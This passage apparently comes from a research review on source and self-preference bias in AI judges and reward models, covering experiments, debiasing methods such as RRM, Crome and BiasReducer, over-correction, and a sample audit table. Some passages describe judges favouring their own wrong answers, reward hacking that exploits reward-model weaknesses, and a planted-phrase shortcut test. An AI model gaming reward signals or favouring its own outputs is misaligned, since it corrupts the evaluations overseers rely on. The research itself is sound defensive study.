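| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Clumsy synonyms might have made the judge's answer worse. Mahbub and Feng tested this by collecting 2,500 human judgements on 500 edited answers, and people saw no difference in quality. The judges' preferences also changed more when the edited answer was their own than when two other models had written the pair. Both results suggest that familiarity with the wording affects the judges' preferences, but it is less clear that the effect works through recognition. Mistral's accuracy improved the most, yet it hardly ever recognised its own answers, even before the edit.

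Paraphrasing had the opposite effect from synonym replacement. When the judge paraphrased the other model's answer, putting both answers in the judge's style, it preferred its own wrong answer more often than before. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, a judge chooses the answer it agrees with. But the judge's paraphrase might also weaken an argument it disagrees with, and the published quality checks cover the synonym replacements but not the paraphrases.

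Code allows a stricter check that content is unchanged. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle programs and discarded the 2% whose output changed. After the restyling, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct program more often in comparisons against five of six competing models, and equally often against the sixth.

Roytburg and colleagues ran the same reading test with their control for hard questions, which replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over other models' by 6.5 points. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B instead favoured other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 points respectively. Mahbub and Feng had also found harmful self-preference only in their larger judges.

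Other studies keep the text the same and change only the stated author. Chae and colleagues point out that when researchers add author labels to model-written posts, the text still carries traces of the model that wrote it, and these can influence the judge along with the label.

Rewriting responses in a different style has not completely removed self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote responses in a humorous style, and the two reported self-preference scores fell to 1.2% and 5.9%. The content of the responses may explain the remaining self-preference. Rewriting for style would also not show whether a reward model tolerates errors that its base model shares with a source, because a careful rewriter keeps the false claims, so both versions contain them.

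## Reducing source dependence in data collection and training

A preference for source A does the most harm when a reward model compares responses from different sources, for instance when a developer ranks models by reward or picks the best answer from several models. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, and the quality difference between their answers has a standard deviation of one point across prompts. With a constant bonus of 0.5 for A, the reward model scores A's answer higher 69% of the time, so a ranking would put A well ahead. The effect on picking the best answer is smaller. The reward model picks A's answer over a better one from B on 19% of all prompts, but only when the two are close in quality, so the average quality of the selected answers falls by just 0.05 points.

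The bonus cancels if all the candidates come from one policy and all receive it equally. But the reward model bases the bonus on the text, and some of a policy's responses will resemble A's more than others do. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, scores several responses to each prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. If one of eight equally good responses resembles A's, the bonus puts it 0.44 points above the average and the other seven 0.06 below. Training then makes A's style more common until nearly every response has it.

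Experiments have shown this kind of drift for length. When Liu, Miao and colleagues used GRPO with a Mistral-based reward model, the average answer from Qwen3 4B grew from 274 words to 331, while an independent AI judge's quality rating hardly changed (4.24 to 4.29 out of 10). In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that did better on pairs where the right answer has the plainer style tended to produce policies that relied less on style. Neither experiment tested whether a policy learned to write like a particular source.

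Fein and colleagues advise developers to consider style when pairing a reward model with a policy, because a reward model that favours its base model's style may give too much reward to a policy from the same family. However, avoiding related models altogether could hurt training, because Malik and colleagues got poor results with reward models from another lineage. They found a smaller drop in performance when the reward model had learned from different prompts.

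### Choosing who writes the responses

The surest way to keep authorship from predicting the label is to take both responses in a pair from the same source. However, the dataset then contains no direct comparisons between strong and weak models' answers, and responses from one model tend to be alike. This design also doesn't remove bias toward particular sources that the reward model inherits from its base model, because a constant bonus for a source cancels within every pair and so doesn't affect the training loss.

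Yang and colleagues recommend keeping pairs from different sources but balancing the winners so that each source wins half of its comparisons against every other source. If A won 700 of 1,000 pairs against B, a designer could drop 400 of A's wins at random. A probe given only the source of each response would then do no better than chance.

Dropping wins at random can introduce the opposite bias, though. In the earlier example, A's response is better in 550 pairs, B's is better in 150, and people split evenly on the 300 in which the two are equally good. After the random drop, about 64 of A's 150 wins among the equally good pairs remain, along with all 150 of B's. B now wins 70% of the remaining equally good pairs, so a reward model that can detect both quality and authorship will learn to favour B. Balancing the winners only among pairs of equal measured quality is safer, and in this example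 it would mean dropping nothing.

Using many generators makes each one's habits less informative about the labels, but the generators' win rates can still predict the labels, as they did with EmoPrefer's seven sources. Adding generators also costs money, and adding weak ones produces pairs that are too easy for the reward model to learn much from.

A designer can break the link between source and style more directly by giving each generator randomly chosen style instructions. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for, specifies styles along five dimensions, such as formality and conciseness, with five levels each. Every prompt gets four responses in clearly different styles from a pool of seven models. *RMGAP* assigns the styles by a fixed rule, but someone collecting preferences could assign them at random, independently of the source.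 Each source would then write in every style, which provides the overlap that ordinary datasets lack, and differences in win rate between styles would measure their effect on annotators.

Random instructions vary only the dimensions the designer lists, and earlier experiments showed that classifiers can still recognise a model that follows formatting instructions. Some models may also write worse in an unfamiliar style. Quality control adds more work. Zhou and Li started with 3,371 candidate prompts and finished with 1,097 benchmark items, after checks by several AI reviewers and a manual inspection of a fifth of the items.

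### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Developers with an existing dataset can add training pairs without collecting new responses. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this by recombining responses across prompts. For each prompt, it combines the chosen and rejected responses with the two responses from each of two other prompts. These six responses make 15 pairs, 14 of them new. It always labels a response written for the prompt as better than one from another prompt, and labels two responses from other prompts as a tie.

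In the running example, A wins 70% of its comparisons with B, and a scorer that uses only the source gives A a lead of 0.85 points. After recombination, nine of the 15 pairs contain one response from each source. A wins the original pair 70% of the time, but the other eight favour neither source on average. A therefore wins 52% of the mixed-source comparisons, and the scorer's best-fitting lead falls to 0.09.

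However, as with the wrong-prompt test, a reward model could give every off-topic response the same low score and still add 0.85 for A's style when a response is on topic. Such a model would fit the ties, the borrowed responses and the original labels. Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that their augmented data remove the influence of such artifacts on the label, but the training set still contains the original pairs, in which style and label are correlated.

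The RRM paper tested for this kind of shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. It then added the phrase at random to a policy's responses and had reward models pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model. Because these responses were on topic, the result suggests that RRM reduces the shortcut in practice, even though its labels do not rule it out. However, a planted phrase is much simpler than a source's whole style.

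On RewardBench, RRM raised a Gemma-based reward model's average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the harder chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and programming. They also used each reward model to train a policy with DPO. The policy trained with RRM wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.5% instead of 33.5%. Without length control, the win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of the apparent gain depends on the length adjustment.

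*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the recombined pairs effective. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, object that such methods control length and content too loosely. They rewrite a response at different lengths while keeping its meaning, and count how often the reward model's preference flips. If more than half of the comparisons flip, they add the length-adjusted pair to the training data with the opposite label. They also add pairs of similar length in which one response has worse content.

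Kim and colleagues assume that any preference between responses of equal length reflects content. If the reward model also favours A's vocabulary, their method would wrongly treat that preference as a judgement of quality. Adapting the method to authorship would require rewriting the whole style of a response, and someone would have to check the new labels without relying on the reward model.

### Editing quality on purpose

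*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a training method that changes the quality of a response while leaving its style largely alone. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy. It then makes the better answer worse on one attribute, or the worse answer better. Each edited answer forms a "causal pair" with its original, and the direction of the edit determines which of the two is labeled as better.

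Crome also uses "neutral pairs", which attach two answers to an unrelated question and count as ties. The answers come from the original data or from the causal pairs, so the ties also cover changes in style that accompany an edit to quality, such as extra length in a clearer answer. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. The training loss is

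loss = −Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where the first sum covers the original and causal pairs, the second covers the neutral pairs, and d is the difference in score within a neutral pair. The weight λ is 1 in their experiments. A neutral pair adds 0.69 to the loss if its scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by two points. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign in the second term that would push the scores apart, contrary to its description.)

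In theory, causal pairs work because subtracting the original answer from the edited one cancels everything the edit left unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which every attribute is either present or absent, and each edit changes one quality attribute without affecting style. A regression that favours sparse solutions then approximately recovers how much each quality attribute matters. With k quality attributes, ℓ irrelevant ones and m edited examples, part of the error grows like √(log(k + ℓ)/m). If k is 5, increasing ℓ from 100 to 10,000 raises this part by only about 40%, so the designer does not need to list every quirk of style. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real edits often do change style, so the result motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works in practice.

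They trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy for the Bradley-Terry versions.

| Base model | Average, ordinary | Average, RRM | Average, Crome | Hard chat, RRM | Hard chat, Crome | Safety, RRM | Safety, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% | 69.15% | 65.83% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% | 59.65% | 58.66% | 72.43% | 78.92% |
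| Gemma 2 2B | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% | 49.34% | 53.62% | 50.07% | 60.00% |

Crome has the highest average score with all three base models, but RRM scores higher on hard chat questions with two of them. Crome's largest gains over RRM are in safety, which suggests that the reward models partly learned what makes a good answer from Gemini. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, Gemma 3 27B, and Crome still beat RRM. They take this as evidence that Crome's strength comes from its method, but the editor was still three times the size of the reward model.

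This experiment also included reWordBench, which alters prompts and responses in ways that should not change the right choice. Crome scored 67.9%, RRM 64.7% and ordinary training 60.0%. These results are better evidence than the RewardBench results that the method reduces reliance on surface features.

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relationship between quality and reward would stay the same if another model generated the answers, while the correlations with style might change. Removing source confounding requires this assumption, but they did not test it by changing the generator. Gemini, which edits the answers, is also a new source. Its text is preferred when it improves an answer and rejected when it damages one, so its style predicts the label unless about as many pairs of each kind remain after filtering. A content-blind probe that treats edited text as a separate source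 would detect an imbalance.

A variant of the neutral pairs looks more promising for authorship. It rewrites the rejected answer with the chosen answer's content, keeps the rejected answer's style, and labels the rewrite and the chosen answer a tie. If A and B wrote the originals, the reward model is trained on the same content in both styles under a prompt that fits it, so it can't learn to score the two equally by ignoring off-topic text. This variant did best on reWordBench, although Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rewritten content never matches perfectly.

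Another option is to restrict the reward model's inputs. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models that receive only scores on a written list of criteria, so they have less room to learn biases that the list does not cover. A judge that favours one source could still pass that bias on through the scores. The reward model can also learn the wrong weights from the labels. In the paper, sycophancy received a positive weight even though the written principles behind the labels discouraged it, so the paper also fits a version that forbids positive weights on undesirable behaviour.

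### Correcting a trained reward model

A developer who cannot retrain a reward model, or wants to avoid the cost, can instead change its internal activations while it scores a response. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) do this in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They look for neurons whose activity correlates with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the prompt. They fix these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values so that they no longer contribute to differences in score.

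The effects on benchmarks were small. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model, GRM, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another, FsfairX. The corrected reward models were more useful for labelling training data. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to choose DPO pairs for Llama 3 8B, the correction raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 50.1%, while its answers stayed about the same length.

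BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, edits the weights w that turn the hidden state h into a score. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each one, it trains a detector on natural differences between responses and, for all but hedging, on controlled rewrites. It then finds the direction C in which the hidden state varies with the detector's output, and replaces w with

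w′ = w − λ [(w · C)/(C · C)] C.

At λ = 1, the score no longer changes when the hidden state moves along C. BiasReducer picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. Given a new set of responses, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the score varies with each and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies one edit or combines several. This step does not use the preference labels.

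To test the method, Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from a release of Chatbot Arena votes. They looked for pairs in which people preferred a response over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Original | Further training with RRM's method | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 22.90% | 30.20% | 39.65% |
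| GRM 3B | 36.20% | 40.30% | 43.55% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.30% | 27.50% | 56.05% |
| InternLM2 7B | 50.70% | 48.90% | 69.55% |
| GRM 8B | 34.10% | 41.20% | 45.15% |
| Average | 32.84% | 37.62% | 50.79% |

These scores need the same caution as those on EmoPrefer's counter-stereotypical pairs, because Liu, Miao and colleagues selected the pairs by label, keeping those in which people preferred the shorter response. A coin toss would score 50%, and always picking the shorter response would score 100%. A higher score could therefore mean better judgement or a new bias towards short answers. Testing on pairs in which people preferred the longer response as well would help distinguish the two.

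The policy training results are somewhat reassuring. With the edited reward model, Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53. Llama 3.2 3B's answers shrank from 318 words to 291, and their rating stayed at about 4.0.

*HARVE* (2026), an earlier method for editing the same weights, removes several directions at once. It finds them using pairs that each contain a good response and a version that exploits a weakness of the reward model. Removing several directions might work better for authorship than removing one, given the evidence that style bias is hard to remove with simple linear fixes, but *HARVE* targets other kinds of reward hacking.

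Published tests of the methods from RRM to *HARVE* cover length, formatting, planted phrases, general robustness and behaviours such as sycophancy, but not source itself. The two direct attempts to address source are the score offsets that Zhu and colleagues used and the three-headed reward model for EmoPrefer, both described earlier.

### Correcting too much

Efforts to remove length bias have gone too far in some reward models. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to mathematics questions, averaging 184 words, with correct answers that a model had padded to 477. Several recent reward models, trained on data curated to discourage a preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was padded than when it was concise.

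Shinoda and colleagues' tests of FsfairX show how a correction can reverse a bias. In RM-Bench, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the less elaborate style in hard pairs. In normal pairs, both answers have the same style.

| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Selected neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
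| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length raises accuracy on the hard pairs by 30 points but lowers it on the easy pairs by almost as much, and overall accuracy stays the same. The reward model now does better when the right answer is plain. Testing only the hard pairs would make this correction look by far the best.

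The strength of a correction also matters. Fein and colleagues added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured whether reward models preferred high confidence when they had judged the question correctly. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between the two was 0.18. Removing the directions associated with confidence raised it to 0.39, but removing 1.5 times as much lowered it to 0.01. For the Llama-based Skywork model, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the stated confidence had been carrying useful information there.

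Source is especially easy to overcorrect for because so much real quality varies with it. In the earlier matching example, A's answers scored 1.1 points higher on average, of which 0.6 came from being right more often. Right answers scored 3.0 for A and 2.5 for B. A developer who subtracts the full 1.1 from A's scores lowers A's right answers to 1.9, which is 0.6 below B's. Subtracting 0.5 makes equally correct answers score the same, and A still leads on average because it is right more often. Even 0.5 may be too much if A's explanations are better.

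Style can be part of quality. In one *RMGAP* item, one user wants a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another wants an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the suitable response out of four only 49% of the time. Making a reward model less sensitive to style could lower that accuracy, so a benchmark like *RMGAP* is a useful check on such corrections.

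### Testing on sources the reward model has not seen

Ordinary test sets contain new prompts answered by the same models that appear in the training data, so a reward model can score well on them by learning which models usually win. A stricter test holds out every response from some models. Because related models share identifying features, an auditor should hold out whole families, along with any models trained on their output.

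A reward model's accuracy can drop on new sources for reasons other than reliance on authorship. Suppose a model is right on 74% of pairs from familiar sources but 66% of pairs between C and D, which were absent from its training. C and D may be closer in quality, which would make their pairs harder to judge. To separate the two explanations, the auditor trains a second reward model on the same number of pairs, including some from C and D, and tests both models on the same new prompts. If the second is right on 71% of the C–D pairs, including these sources in training raised accuracy by five points. Some of that gain may reflect legitimate knowledge, such as the kinds of mistake C tends to make.

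The two reward models will make the same choice on most test pairs, so those pairs won't distinguish them. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of labels needed by searching a large pool for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most and labeling only those. An auditor could use this method to find where familiarity with a source changes a reward model's choice. Because the pairs are selected for extreme disagreement, results on them can't replace accuracy on a random sample.

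### A short audit report

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each pairing of sources and for the pairs in which the source that usually wins lost. A short table accompanying a dataset or reward model could list these results with those of the other tests. The example below uses invented figures for a dataset with two sources and a reward model trained on it.

| Entry | Example |
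|---|---|
| Sources, with versions and instructions | A and B, default settings |
| Pairs and wins | 1,000 pairs, 700 won by A |
| Labels | One person per pair; a second person agreed on 75% of a sample |
| Accuracy of a source classifier on pairs | 97% |
| Accuracy of a source-only probe | 70% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on the same pairs | 74% |
| Reward model picks A when people picked A, and when they picked B | 85% and 51% |
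| Reward model and people pick A when both responses are equally correct | 62% and 54% |
| Effect of A's style on the score, from double rewrites | +0.3, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Accuracy on held-out sources, without and with training on them | 66% and 71% |

The reward model's 74% is only four points above the probe's 70%, but the next row shows that the reward model also responds to individual answers. If it recognised only the source, it would pick A equally often whichever response people preferred. The clearest sign that it favours one source is the eight-point gap between the reward model and people on equally correct responses. The rewriting result suggests that style contributes to this gap.

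The first few rows need only the dataset's records, so anyone who releases preference data can publish them with little effort. The rows on the reward model apply only to the sources in the table. A developer who uses the reward model to score a new model's responses should repeat those tests with the new model included.
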